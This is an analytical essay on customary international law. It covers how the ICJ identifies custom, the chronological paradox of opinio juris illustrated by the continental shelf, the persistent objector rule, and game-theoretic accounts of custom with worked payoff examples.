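Kirgis avoided the danger shown in the last row by adding that consistent practice is enough only if no evidence shows that states act without any sense of obligation. For red carpets, there is plenty of such evidence. He also thought that judges most readily let one element make up for a lack of the other when the conduct is destabilizing or morally repugnant, such as aggression. A seabed boundary is neither, so even his scale gives the 2023 judgment only modest support. Alexianu compares the Court's reasoning to the scale and finds that reasoning unconvincing where some states have taken the opposite legal position and there is an obvious practical motive for the practice.

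The scale can be understood in two ways, and only the second conflicts with the Commission. Practice may be *evidence* of acceptance, as when a navy gives up something valuable that it could easily have kept. Or practice may *replace* acceptance, so that a rule exists whether or not anybody regards it as law. The Court described its own step as using practice as evidence. But a longer record of restraint is no better evidence if other motives explain it equally well.

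In a 2001 article, the international lawyer Anthea Roberts distinguished two kinds of custom. In traditional custom, lawyers infer a rule from many instances of what states do. In modern custom, they start from general statements, such as treaties and UN declarations, and give less weight to conduct. The ban on torture is a typical example of modern custom, since almost all governments condemn torture, though many practice it. Roberts wanted to reconcile the two kinds by judging a proposed rule both on how well it describes what states do and on how good it is in substance.

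That second question is hard to reconcile with the ICJ's approach in the *Arrest Warrant* case, where the gravity of the alleged crimes didn't change what states had accepted. If a rule's merits help decide whether it exists, a judge can no longer report a bad rule as neutrally as a good one. Still, Roberts's distinction describes a real difference in how lawyers argue. The 2023 judgment is hard to classify under it, because the Court counted what states had done, in the traditional way, but may have been persuaded mainly by a treaty.

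### When the Court simply asserts a rule

The German lawyer Stefan Talmon argued in 2015 that the Court often uses neither approach and that its main method is simply to assert that a rule is customary. He did find cases of deduction, which Worster reports he divided into three types. The Court may derive a rule from a broader principle, from the functions of an organization, or by analogy with an existing rule. In a 2014 order in a case between Timor-Leste and Australia, for example, it suggested that a state's right to communicate confidentially with its lawyers might follow from the equality of states.

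Wood and his co-author Omri Sender replied that assertion is a way of drafting a judgment, not a method of finding custom. Judges may have studied the practice carefully and published only their conclusion, and they have little reason to prove a rule again when both parties accept it. Poor reasoning also doesn't change what custom is. The rule that states may not torture prisoners doesn't become doubtful because a judge declares it without argument.

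The reply is right about the law, but it does little to help people who have to rely on the judgment. Custom has no official text, so lawyers treat the Court's statement of a rule as strong evidence of that rule, and they can't check how the Court inferred it if the Court didn't explain. Leaving out the explanation does the least harm when the rule is already familiar, and more when states disagree about it, as Nicaragua and Colombia did.

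EJIL:Talk!'s *Induction, Assertion and the Limits of the Existing Methodologies to Identify Customary International Law*, a 2015 response to Talmon, suggests that a court may prefer to assert custom because the announced method is too demanding to use in the open. With more than 190 states, a critic can always ask for more instances of practice or better proof of belief, and most rules look weaker under scrutiny. So the Court tends to apply the full method when it wants to *reject* a claimed custom, with *Nicaragua v. United States* and some cases about local custom as exceptions. The reception of the 2023 judgment fits this explanation well. The Court tried, briefly, to affirm a disputed rule by induction, and critics at once objected that it had left out the contrary practice and the *opinio juris*.

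In its unanimous advisory opinion of July 23, 2025, on states' obligations concerning climate change, the International Court of Justice held that customary law obliges states to prevent significant harm to the environment and to cooperate in protecting it. For the duty to prevent harm, the judges relied largely on the Court's earlier decisions. They held that this duty isn't confined to direct harm across a border and therefore covers the climate system. They didn't survey governments' conduct on emissions to find out whether governments acted out of a sense of legal obligation.

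One can defend this as interpretation. Once states have accepted a general duty, a court can apply it to a new kind of harm without proving a new custom, much as a rule against poisoning covers poisons invented later. But governments that accepted the duty for a factory polluting a neighbor's river may not have accepted it for gases that mix with everyone else's, and it is often unclear whether a court is applying a rule or extending it. The judges were less definite about a human right to a healthy environment, which they called essential for the enjoyment of other rights without stating plainly whether it is customary law.

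### What do judges cite?

A few scholars have counted what judges cite. Choi and Gulati (2016), in *Customary International Law*, asked what evidence courts use to decide what custom is. The question had become urgent around 2003, when lawyers were debating whether Iraq's new government had to repay Saddam Hussein's debts. *Theoretical Approaches to CIL and Its Interpretation* (Fortuna, Gorobets et al., 2024) reports Choi and Gulati's results for the ICJ. The judges hardly examined what states had done. They used standard evidence such as diplomatic correspondence and national legislation in only a small minority of cases, and in the overwhelming majority they cited treaties and other forward-looking documents. Choi and Gulati found this strange, because states often write a treaty when no custom exists.

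National courts seem to do much the same. Scoville's *Finding Customary International Law* analyzes citations in American federal opinions since 2004, including the form, quality and geographical origin of the authorities cited. Lawfare's *How Do American Courts (and Scholars) Ascertain Customary International Law?* also draws on citation data and concludes that federal courts say they accept the established doctrine but don't follow it.

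These counts are good evidence of how judges justify their findings but weaker evidence of how they reach them. A judge who cites only a treaty may have read a long survey of practice in the pleadings. The treaty may also record an existing custom, as the Genocide Convention seems to. Courts also often mention custom when nobody disputes it, so a fairer test would include only cases where the parties disagreed about the rule. Even so, if judges usually compared motives and studied exceptions, their written judgments would probably show more sign of it.

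The German lawyer Niels Petersen, who has also studied the ICJ's decisions systematically, explains the pattern by the Court's need to appear impartial. The judges can't examine every state, and if they selected examples, they could be accused of picking the ones that suited their conclusion. A widely ratified treaty or an earlier judgment looks more neutral. This resembles the EJIL:Talk! explanation, but here the concern is bias in the sample as well as its size.

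### Who decides what counts as practice?

A deeper problem is that someone has to decide what to count before counting anything. A chapter in Fortuna and colleagues rejects the usual picture, which it compares to digging for gold, with lawyers sieving through state practice to find the rule. States do countless things, and nobody can pick out the relevant ones without some idea of which rule they might support. Torture and pollution are widespread and persistent, yet no court counts them as practice in favor of a right to torture or pollute. According to the chapter, *opinio juris* therefore operates twice, first to select the acts that count as practice and then to turn that practice into law.

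This goes too far if it means that lawyers can't describe conduct at all until they know what states believe. In the *Asylum* case, the ICJ could describe how governments had let refugees leave and then explain why this proved no duty. But it is hard to deny the more modest point that a lawyer needs a candidate rule to choose the evidence, and the count of 51 out of 55 illustrates it. Colombia reasonably left out the 38 submissions that couldn't have encroached on a neighbor. It is less obvious whether to leave out boundary treaties and pleadings before other tribunals. Robinson attributed the 51 submissions to 39 states. If none of them were among Tomka's 20 states on the other side, those 20 would be about a third of the total. At least one state, the Maldives, acted both ways, so someone also has to decide which of its acts counts.

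The description of each act also matters, because the same submission can be accurately described in three ways that support different conclusions. "Declined to claim seabed within a neighbor's 200 miles" suggests a rule about who owns the seabed. "Left a contested area out of a technical filing" suggests good procedural sense, and "left the boundary for later talks" suggests no view about ownership.

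Worster makes a related complaint about sampling. Courts look for the states that the rule affects most, or for a spread of regions and legal systems, rather than choosing states at random, and they set no standard in advance for how much evidence is enough. He adds that strict induction would let a single contrary instance refute a rule, which is too strict a test for a standard of conduct. His point about fixing the amount of evidence in advance is stronger. If a court announced, before knowing the result, which states and acts it would count, it would still be making a judgment, but the losing side could at least see what the judgment was.

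## How can a belief in an obligation help to create it?

The two-element test works most easily on old rules. If governments spare a visiting president from prosecution because they think a century-old rule protects him, they are right about the law. A new rule is harder to explain, because states apparently have to accept it as law before it is law. Marcos, in *Addressing the Chronological Paradox of CIL*, imagines wealthy states that begin donating vaccines to poorer ones during a pandemic and eventually come to believe they have a legal duty to donate. Lawyers then identify a new customary rule. But if that rule is the only possible source of the duty, how did the donors come to believe in the duty before the rule existed?

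Scholars call this the chronological paradox. It can be set out as an argument:

1. A new customary rule comes into existence only if states generally follow a practice with *opinio juris*.
2. *Opinio juris* is the belief that the legal duty or right in question already exists.
3. Until the customary rule exists, there is no such duty or right.
4. So the states whose belief creates the rule are mistaken about the law (from 1, 2 and 3).
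5. A way of making law cannot depend on its makers' being mistaken about the law.
6. So no new customary rule can come into existence.

Customary rules do come into existence, so at least one of premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 must be false. *The Chronological Paradox in Customary International Law* (Levine, 2005) argues that the existing answers all give up either the law's created character, meaning that states make it, or its normativity, meaning that it gives states real obligations.

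### A claim to the seabed

The law of the continental shelf is a good test because we can date its beginning. On September 28, 1945, President Harry Truman proclaimed that the United States regarded the natural resources of the shelf off its coasts "as appertaining to the United States". No general rule at the time gave coastal states the seabed beyond their narrow territorial waters, and Truman cited none. He argued that control by the coastal state was "reasonable and just" because developing or conserving these resources required cooperation from the shore, and because the shelf was an extension of the land mass. He also mentioned the world's need for new sources of petroleum.

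Mexico made a claim a month later, and Argentina followed in 1946. In 1947 Chile and Peru claimed the waters as well as the seabed, out to 200 nautical miles, and the United States protested. In 1951 Lord Asquith, the umpire in an arbitration over Abu Dhabi's offshore oil, found that the shelf doctrine still had too many "ragged ends and unfilled blanks" to be established law. But in 1958 states wrote the coastal state's rights into the Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf. In 1969 the ICJ treated those rights as custom and Truman's proclamation as the starting point of the law on the subject.

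### Can a mistake become true?

The French jurist François Gény, who wrote about custom in private law, accepted that the first believers are wrong. In Marcos's application of Gény's view to states, they mistakenly think that the law obliges them, and when enough of them make this mistake, it produces mutual expectations that become a real obligation. Suppose a rule exists once 60 of 100 states believe in it. The first 59 believers are mistaken, but when the sixtieth joins them, the belief they already held becomes true.

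Some social facts do depend on belief in this way. Marcos mentions a river that marks a frontier only because people believe it does. But if new customs need mistakes, governments that know the law well can't make any. John Tasioulas (2015), in *Customary International Law: A Moral Judgment-Based Account*, objects that law-making loses legitimacy if it can succeed only when the lawmakers are wrong, or pretend to be wrong, about what they are doing. Mattei-Gentili is less troubled, because a custom that rests on a mistake can still exist and bind. Gény's answer does not fit the history of the continental shelf, though. "Appertaining" sounds like an existing right, but if Truman's advisers had thought the law already gave coastal states the shelf, they would probably have said so instead of arguing that giving it to them would be reasonable.

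One can also avoid the mistake by rejecting premise 3 and saying that some law already existed. For Marcos, that law is the general principle of good faith. On his account, good faith first places a group of states under a legal obligation, and their repeated conduct then produces a customary rule for everyone. This might explain why the United States, having claimed its own shelf, had to respect Mexico's similar claim. It is harder to see how good faith could have given the United States a right to its shelf in the first place.

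### Doing without *opinio juris*

The Italian legal philosopher Norberto Bobbio rejected premise 1. According to Mattei-Gentili, he saw only two other ways out of the circle. Either the belief is an error, or the norm exists before anyone believes in it, in which case the belief does nothing to create it. Bobbio found neither satisfactory and concluded that lawyers should drop *opinio juris* as an element of custom. In *A Mystery No Longer?*, Omri Sender and Michael Wood (2017) list others who wanted to do without it, including the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who did so in 1939 but later changed his mind. In *Customary International Law: A Reformulation*, the American lawyer Anthony D'Amato (1998) regretted trying to make the idea objective in an earlier book when he should have "discarded it entirely".

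Dropping *opinio juris* removes the paradox, but it also leaves no way to tell law from a courtesy such as rolling out a red carpet. Practice alone also doesn't show which rule states are following. Brian Lepard, in a chapter of Curtis Bradley's *Custom's Future* (2016), gives the example of states that never arrest foreign ambassadors. Their record fits a rule that forbids all such arrests. It fits equally well a rule that allows arrest for certain crimes, if no ambassador happens to have committed one, or complete freedom to arrest, which states don't use because they want good relations.

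*Distinguishing the Legal Bindingness and Normative Content of Customary International Law*, published by the European Society of International Law, proposes that practice supplies a custom's content while *opinio juris* makes it binding, and that the debate over the paradox is therefore irrelevant. Lepard's example counts against this division, because one needs to know what states think to know a custom's content.

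### What else could acceptance mean?

Most answers reject premise 2 and reinterpret *opinio juris*. One that was common in the nineteenth century treats custom as tacit consent, and *Custom-Making Moment in Customary International Law* notes that the association between custom and consent has been resilient. On this view, Truman in effect made an offer, which other governments accepted by claiming their own continental shelves or by not protesting. Nobody had to believe anything false, and states did create the rule. But custom also binds states that never took a position and states that became independent after the rule had formed, and it is often a fiction to say that all of them consented.

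Tasioulas instead makes *opinio juris* a moral judgment that can take two forms. While a rule is forming, a state judges that the rule would be ethically justified and that it should become law through general practice and the endorsement of other states. Once the rule exists, a state judges that it is law and justifiably so. A state can make either judgment without being mistaken about the law. Sender and Wood quote a similar idea from the 1970s by Raphael Walden, then a lawyer at Israel's foreign ministry, who wrote that states begin by intending to make law and end up believing that they already have it. Lepard defines *opinio juris* more simply, as a general belief among states that it would be good to have a binding legal rule on the matter, either at once or soon.

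We would expect a government to call a rule "reasonable and just" if it thought the rule should become law. The moral part of Tasioulas's answer is harder to apply. He distinguishes a state's moral judgments from its preferences. A landlocked country may prefer one rule while judging that another is right, and only the judgment counts, because law claims a moral right to obedience and self-interest can't justify that claim. But he admits that interests often skew such judgments, and an observer could hardly separate what the American government thought was fair from its interest in the oil. It may be enough that a government publicly defends the rule as one that should bind everyone, whatever its private reasons.

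Tasioulas also lets strong *opinio juris* make up for scarce or even contrary practice, especially if the moral case for a rule is strong. If believing that something should be law counts as *opinio juris*, this approach makes it easy to mistake the law governments want for the law they have accepted. The International Law Commission's insistence on practice guards against that mistake.

In his second report for the United Nations commission (2014), Wood suggested that the phrase "accepted as law" does much to overcome the paradox. Tasioulas quotes this remark and replies that the phrase makes the paradox plainer, because it implies that states must accept a practice as already legal before it can become legal. But the word "accept" is ambiguous. One can accept that a contract exists, or accept an offer and thereby create one. Wood's suggestion works only if "accept" has the second sense,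 and the Commission never clearly chose between the two. Marcos complains that the Commission's 2018 conclusions don't address the paradox directly.

### The other half of the Latin phrase

The full phrase is *opinio juris sive necessitatis*, a belief in law *or necessity*, but lawyers usually shorten it to *opinio juris*. Austria objected to this omission in the United Nations' *Comments and observations received from Governments* (2018). It argued that *sive*, "or", gives necessity a status of its own, and that states have considered some otherwise unlawful conduct politically, economically or morally necessary. The Commission's final conclusions still refer only to a sense of legal right or obligation.

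Necessity would help with premise 2 because a government can know that its conduct has no legal basis yet and still think it has to act. Truman's reference to the need for petroleum fits this well. But political and economic necessity are very close to expediency, which the ICJ counted against Colombia's claimed custom in the *Asylum* case. Almost any government can say that it needs what it is claiming. The belief would have to be that states in general need a rule, or it would not distinguish an emerging rule from a grab for resources. This is close to Lepard's view. Tasioulas reads "necessity" as moral necessity, but Bobbio thought it unclear whether the word meant necessity in general, legal necessity or a wish to avoid sanctions.

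### A rule first, a law later

Mattei-Gentili holds that states need only a normative expectation, roughly in Bicchieri's sense, and no belief about existing law. The expectations can therefore grow out of the practice. In 1945 the United States couldn't yet count on anyone to respect its claim to its continental shelf. A few years later, governments that had claimed their own shelves could hardly object when a neighbor did the same.

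David Lefkowitz (2008), in *(Dis)solving the Chronological Paradox in Customary International Law*, distinguishes the creation of a customary rule from its recognition as law, which lawyers tend to treat as one event. The rule comes into existence when states believe there is a standard they ought to follow. It is law because officials follow a shared rule for identifying law, which Hart called a rule of recognition, and that rule treats custom as a source of law. In a village, the neighbors might make the custom and a judge might recognize it. Between states, governments do both, so it looks as though they must believe in the law to create it.

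Hart himself denied that international law had a rule of recognition. Lefkowitz replies that such a rule can make norms legal even if it provides no authority to settle disputes about them. He leaves aside how the first officials acquired their positions. An office seems to depend on earlier rules, so the paradox might arise again with those rules.

Courtesy is the more pressing problem for Mattei-Gentili and Lefkowitz. Governments also think that they ought to follow certain courtesies, and that others expect them to. If the rule of recognition turned every such standard into law, a breach of etiquette would be illegal. The rule therefore has to select some standards, and the obvious test is whether states accept them as law. But that brings back the question of what a state accepts when the standard isn't law yet. Walden and Tasioulas handle courtesy better, because a government can believe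 that a rule about the seabed should be legally binding without believing the same about a rule on carpets. Mattei-Gentili and Lefkowitz better explain, though, how a shared standard can grow from practice before anyone calls it law.

The table shows what each answer implies about the continental shelf.

| Answer | United States in 1945 | States that followed, 1945–1958 | After general acceptance |
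|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake that becomes true | Wrongly believed that coastal states already owned the resources | Shared the mistake | Held the same belief, now true |
| No *opinio juris* | Its belief is irrelevant | Only their conduct matters | The rule rests on the practice |
| Tacit consent | Proposed a rule | Agreed by making claims or staying silent | Regarded the agreement as binding |
| A judgment that it should be law | Thought coastal states should have the right | Came to the same view | Believed that it was law, and rightly so |
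| Necessity | Thought control of the shelf was needed | Felt the same need | Believed that the law now met the need |
| Normative expectations | Wanted others to respect its claim but couldn't yet rely on it | Began to expect respect for one another's claims | Knew that they all expected it |
| A rule first, a law later | Put forward a standard | Came to share the standard | Recognized it as law in their role as officials |

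### What an observer sees while a rule is forming

Someone who applied the Commission's tests in 1947 would have looked for governments saying that custom already gave them rights to the continental shelf. If they had found few such statements, they should have concluded that no rule existed yet, but not that none was forming.

Suppose that governments make such statements in 70 percent of cases when a rule is established, but in only 5 percent when a rule is forming or a claim is failing. If an observer finds no such statement, the odds of an established rule over a failing claim are multiplied by 0.30/0.95, so they fall to about a third of what they were. The odds of a *forming* rule over a failing claim are multiplied by 0.95/0.95, so they stay the same. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how the best evidence of an established rule may not help an observer judge whether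 a new one is forming.

Other evidence is more useful at this stage. Truman defended a right for any coastal state, not just the United States, which made his claim easy to copy. It also matters who copies a claim and what others protest about. Wood's second report quotes the Belgian jurist Charles de Visscher, who compared custom to a road forming across vacant land, where powerful or frequent users leave deeper footprints. The first people to cross don't have to believe that a road exists, and they don't know whether one will form.

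Protests can mislead as well. In the late 1940s the 200-mile claims of Chile and Peru looked like failures beside Truman's, yet by the 1980s states generally accepted that coastal states had resource rights out to that distance. Similarly, Lepard points out that the first state to depart from an old rule looks like a violator, even if it is trying out a new rule that others will later adopt.

### Objecting in time

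Under conclusion 15 of the United Nations' International Law Commission, a state that objected to a customary rule while it was forming is not bound by the rule for as long as it maintains its objection. The state must object clearly and make its objection known to other states. Lawyers call such a state a persistent objector. Lepard notes that even a persistent objector is bound by peremptory norms, the small class of rules from which no state may depart.

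In its 1951 judgment on Norwegian fishing limits, the ICJ considered a supposed rule that a state could claim the water inside a bay only if a line across the bay's mouth was at most ten miles long. The Court held that this was not a general rule, and added that it could not have bound Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed applying it to the Norwegian coast.

Custom has no adoption date, so a careful government has to object before it knows whether a rule will form. A government that rejected coastal states' rights to the continental shelf in 1946 could have become a persistent objector. If it first objected in 1970, it was too late, and acting on the objection would have broken the law. At some point between those dates an objection stopped being effective, but nobody could have said exactly when.

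An objection is also evidence about the rule. If one government formally reserves its position, it probably thinks that others are making law, since it would have little reason to do so over a courtesy. If many governments object, especially those most affected, there may be no general acceptance and so no rule to be exempt from.

Tacit consent explains the exemption well, since a state that objects hasn't consented. It explains the deadline less well, because if only consent bound states, newly independent ones could presumably refuse old rules. The deadline makes more sense if states make custom collectively and a dissenter can be excused only while they are still making it.

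Sender and Wood cite an international lawyers' committee that found no judicial decision challenging the persistent objector rule. They also cite a scholar who distinguishes the legal right to disagree from the ability to keep disagreeing. The United States refused for decades to accept territorial seas wider than three miles, but most other coastal states claimed more, and in 1988 the United States extended its own to twelve.

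## Is customary law anything more than a pattern of self-interest?

The United States defended the three-mile limit for decades and then gave it up, and self-interest can explain both decisions without any sense of legal obligation (*opinio juris*). A country with a large navy benefits from narrow territorial seas because its warships can sail closer to other coasts. That benefit shrinks once most other states claim wider seas. In *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999), the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argued that customary law in general works this way. States pursue their interests, their conduct sometimes becomes regular, and lawyers call the regularity a custom. If they are right, *opinio juris* explains nothing, because states would behave the same way without it.

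### Four patterns without a duty

Goldsmith and Posner used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They sorted the conduct that lawyers call custom into coincidence of interest, coercion, bilateral cooperation and bilateral coordination. In the tables below, state A's payoff comes first and higher numbers are better. The numbers and stories are illustrations.

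In a coincidence of interest, each state does what it would have done anyway. For example, two navies at war might each leave the other side's fishing boats alone, even though they could seize them, because the boats are worth less than the time a warship would spend on them.

| | B leaves boats alone | B seizes boats |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves boats alone** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A seizes boats** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

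Navies A and B each get one point more by leaving the boats alone, whatever the other does. Neither is holding back for the other's sake, though an onlooker would see mutual restraint.

Coercion requires a strong state, A, and a weak one, B. Suppose A wants B to stop trading with A's enemy and can seize B's ships if B continues.

| | B stops trading | B keeps trading |
|---|---|---|
| **A will seize ships that trade** | 4, 1 | 3, 0 |
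| **A will let them pass** | 4, 1 | 1, 3 |

If B keeps trading, A does better by seizing B's ships, so B believes the threat and stops. A therefore seizes no ships, and the record shows only a neutral country that stays out of the war trade.

When two states cooperate, each is tempted to cheat, for example by opening the other's diplomatic mail, but both do better if neither cheats.

| | B leaves the mail sealed | B opens it |
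|---|---|---|
| **A leaves the mail sealed** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A opens it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If the two governments meet only once, each does better by opening the mail whatever the other does, so both open it and get 1 instead of 3.

Coordination is the problem that Lewis's conventions solve. Two captains need a flag that means "truce", and they don't care which one it is.

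| | B flies white | B flies green |
|---|---|---|
| **A flies white** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A flies green** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Goldsmith and Posner tested the theory on neutrality, diplomatic immunity, maritime jurisdiction, and prize (the law of capturing ships in war). They concluded that most supposed rules in these areas reflected pure coincidence of interest, and that coercion or repeated bilateral prisoner's dilemmas best explained the rest. They also doubted that the worldwide regularities lawyers describe exist.

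### How long can cooperation last?

Cooperation can survive in a prisoner's dilemma if the two governments expect to meet again. The discount factor, *δ*, is the value today of one point in the next round. A government with *δ* = 0.75 values a point in the next round as much as three quarters of a point now.

Suppose each government leaves the mail sealed until the other opens it, and then opens the other's mail forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. A government that always cooperates gets 3 in every round, which is worth

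3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*)

A government that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *δ*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, so

*δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is the difference between the payoffs from cheating and from mutual distrust. The discount factor also accounts for the chance that the relationship ends. If a government values a point next year at 0.9 of a point now, but thinks there is only a 50 percent chance of dealing with the other side again, its *δ* is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it opens the mail.

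Two governments with *δ* above 0.5 could leave each other's mail alone for a century. Their conduct would be regular, each would lose by abandoning it, and each would punish the other for a breach. Yet the model doesn't include a sense of duty. It also doesn't guarantee cooperation, because if each government expects the other to open its mail, both will open the other's, however patient they are.

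### The fishing boats of Havana

Lawyers often teach custom through *The Paquete Habana*, which the United States Supreme Court decided in 1900. In April 1898, at the start of the Spanish-American War, American warships blockading Cuba captured two small fishing boats, the *Paquete Habana* and the *Lola*, with their catch on board. A federal court condemned the boats as prizes of war, and they sold at auction for $490 and $800. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the captures were unlawful because custom exempted coastal fishing boats from capture.

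Justice Horace Gray traced the exemption for fishing boats to orders Henry IV of England gave in the early fifteenth century. An English admiralty judge had said in 1798 that sparing the boats was only a rule of comity. Gray answered that the century since then had been long enough for a courtesy to grow into law by general assent. Chief Justice Melville Fuller dissented, saying the exemption was still an act of grace that the government could withhold.

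Goldsmith and Posner think neither explanation is needed for the navies' restraint. Seizing a fishing boat worth a few hundred dollars rarely justified a warship's time, and navies did seize boats when they had a reason to. Gray's own survey includes British orders to capture French and Dutch fishing boats in 1798, and British attacks on fisheries in the Sea of Azov during the Crimean War.

The exceptions damage the legal account less than they seem to. The rule, as Gray stated it, did not protect boats that helped the enemy's forces, and it gave way to military necessity. The Azov fisheries, for example, fed the Russian army. A navy following the rule would therefore act almost the same way as one following its self-interest, seizing useful boats and sparing harmless ones. Telling the two apart would require cases in which a boat was harmless but still worth taking.

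The 1898 captures come close to that, though not for the state as a whole. American crews then received a share of the money from captured ships, so a captain might want to seize a boat that was of no use to his government. The four payoff tables can't represent this difference because they treat a state as one actor. By the time the Supreme Court ordered compensation, the war was over and Spain had little to offer in return. The order is therefore some evidence of obligation, but it is weak evidence because the sums were small.

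Detlev Vagts, who described himself as a traditionalist, criticized Goldsmith and Posner's use of historical examples in 2004. Mark Chinen had already replied to them in *Game Theory and Customary International Law*, where he also considers how much insight game theory can offer into international law generally. The most detailed formal reply is *The Customary International Law Game*, by the economist Norman and the international lawyer Trachtman. They object that Goldsmith and Posner assume states' motives are less mixed than they probably are, and that the historical evidence doesn't show custom to be powerless.

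Goldsmith and Posner ask whether custom changes what states do, which is a different question from the International Law Commission's test of whether states accept a practice as law. A state can sincerely accept a rule against something it never wanted to do. Showing that self-interest would have been enough to produce the behavior therefore supports the claim that the rule had no effect, but not the claim that there was no rule.

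### Can cooperation spread beyond two states?

Most customary rules are supposed to bind about 200 states, and Goldsmith and Posner thought that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with so many players required unrealistic assumptions. Norman and Trachtman model custom as a network of bilateral games in which only the injured state retaliates. The model is multilateral because the payoffs can change with the number of states that follow the rule.

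Let *T* be the payoff from cheating a cooperator, *R* the payoff from mutual cooperation and *P* the payoff after cooperation collapses. The required discount factor is (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), as before. The figures below illustrate what might happen as more states join.

| Effect of more states joining | *T* | *R* | *P* | Required *δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Cheating pays more and cooperation less, as in a shared fishery | 6 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.70 |
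| Cooperation pays more, as with a shared technical standard | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

So adding states makes cooperation harder only if the payoffs change in the wrong direction. Even in the fishery, cooperation remains possible if governments are patient and deal with one another often. The number of states that matter may also be small. Norman and Trachtman quote the international lawyer Oscar Schachter, who thought that three or four naval powers had made most of the law of the sea.

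They also argue that states deal with each other on many subjects at once, so a state that breaks a rule on one subject can lose cooperation on another. Suppose two states share both the fishery and the technical standard from the table, and each has a *δ* of 0.6. The fishery rule would fail on its own. If breaking either rule ends cooperation on both, a state that cheats on both gains 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 points now and loses 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 in every later round. The required *δ* is then 4.5/(4.5 + 4.5) = 0.5, so both rules hold. Cheating on the fishery alone is even less attractive, because it gains only 3.5 points and loses the same 4.5 in every later round.

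This depends on governments linking the subjects. A fisheries ministry may not care what happens to the foreign ministry's mail, and Norman and Trachtman acknowledge that a state may have separate reputations in separate fields.

A grim trigger ends useful cooperation forever after one breach, so both sides have a reason to forgive, and a government that expects forgiveness may cheat. Norman and Trachtman therefore consider another strategy, called penance, in which the cheater has to cooperate for one round while its victim cheats. With the original payoffs, a cheater gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, so penance deters cheating when 3*δ* ≥ 2, or *δ* ≥ 2/3. Governments must be more patient for penance to work than for the grim trigger, but the punishment is easier to believe. Norman and Trachtman compare penance to the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility,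 which allow an injured state to take proportionate countermeasures to make the wrongdoer stop and repair the harm.

The model shows that custom *could* affect conduct, and Norman and Trachtman don't claim more than this. They admit that their examples depend on their own judgment about what states stood to gain, so a critic could assign different payoffs to the same history and classify it as a coincidence of interest.

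### Reputation and assurance

Andrew Guzman, another American international lawyer, gave other states' beliefs a larger role. In *Saving Customary International Law*, he set out a general theory of custom that also assumes rational states. In his account, a government that breaks a legal obligation loses some of its reputation for keeping obligations, which makes future partners more reluctant to deal with it. The loss depends on whether other states regard the rule as law, since they are the ones who will revise their opinion of the government.

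Suppose a potential treaty partner thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a government is reliable. Reliable governments break a legal duty 5 percent of the time when tempted, and unreliable ones 50 percent of the time. After one breach, the chance that the government is reliable falls to

(0.8 × 0.05)/(0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29

If the government fails to roll out a red carpet, which both kinds of government fail to do equally often, the estimate stays at 80 percent. So on Guzman's account, acceptance as law has a real effect, because it determines which departures from a pattern damage a government's reputation for keeping its legal commitments.

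Edward Swaine, in *Rational Custom* (2002), considered how well other games, including the stag hunt, fit customary law. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. If a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 and hunting the stag alone yields nothing, a hunter should go for the stag only if the chance that the other will do so is at least 75 percent. Neither gains by abandoning a partner who hunts the stag, but each may doubt that the other will hunt it. Where states face this problem, a public statement that they accept a rule as law could make cooperation possible simply by reassuring the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same statement would give other states no reason to expect cooperation unless the state making it would lose something by breaking it.

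### Does this bring back a sense of obligation?

Norman and Trachtman interpret *opinio juris* as states' intention to propose or accept a legal rule. The rule defines for everyone what counts as cooperation, and calling it law attaches the usual legal consequences to a breach and connects the rule to other legal rules. Accepting a rule helps states coordinate, because a game with patient players has many possible stable outcomes and the players need some way to settle on one.

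Governments in Guzman's theory have no sense of duty in the ordinary meaning of the phrase. They keep a rule because breaking it would leave them worse off. A government that could break the rule secretly, without affecting its later dealings with other governments, would have no reason to comply. No one in the theory resembles Hart's judge, who treats the broken rule as the reason for punishing a thief. When a government commits a breach, the others only lower their estimate of its reliability, and they don't resent the breach or think that the wrongdoer owes anyone an apology.

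These replies explain both compliance and why it matters whether other states regard something as law. They go further than Goldsmith and Posner allowed, but still fall short of what many lawyers mean by acting *from* a sense of obligation. A court that has to decide whether states accept a rule can ignore this gap, because it can use Guzman's evidence without knowing why governments care about their reputations. But someone who wants to predict what a government will do in secret needs to know whether anything besides reputation restrains it.

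The word "self-interest" can also make the dispute look larger than it is. Norman and Trachtman define it as the pursuit of whatever a state prefers, including the good of others. On that definition, a government that gives up a great deal to keep a rule because its ministers care about legality is still acting in its self-interest, so no conduct could count against the theory. Goldsmith and Posner's claim is interesting only if "interest" means something narrower, such as wealth and security, which an observer can measure without knowing whether the state complied.

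### When states stopped granting absolute immunity

The law of state immunity is an example of a customary rule that changed. Under the traditional doctrine of absolute immunity, nobody could sue a state in another country's courts, even over an unpaid bill. As governments did more business abroad, this left more and more traders without a legal remedy. During the twentieth century, most trading states moved to restrictive immunity, which doesn't cover commercial acts. The United States announced its change in the Tate Letter of 1952. The Soviet Union and its allies, whose governments ran their foreign trade, favored the old rule.

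Norman and Trachtman treat sovereign immunity as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each government would like to keep its own immunity from commercial lawsuits, but trade suffers if they all do. A government that insisted on absolute immunity for itself would also have to grant it to others. A uniform rule also saves traders from having to check which doctrine each country follows. When the first states abandoned absolute immunity, others could have accused them of breaking the old rule, but these states gradually accepted the new one, perhaps because they expected to gain from it.

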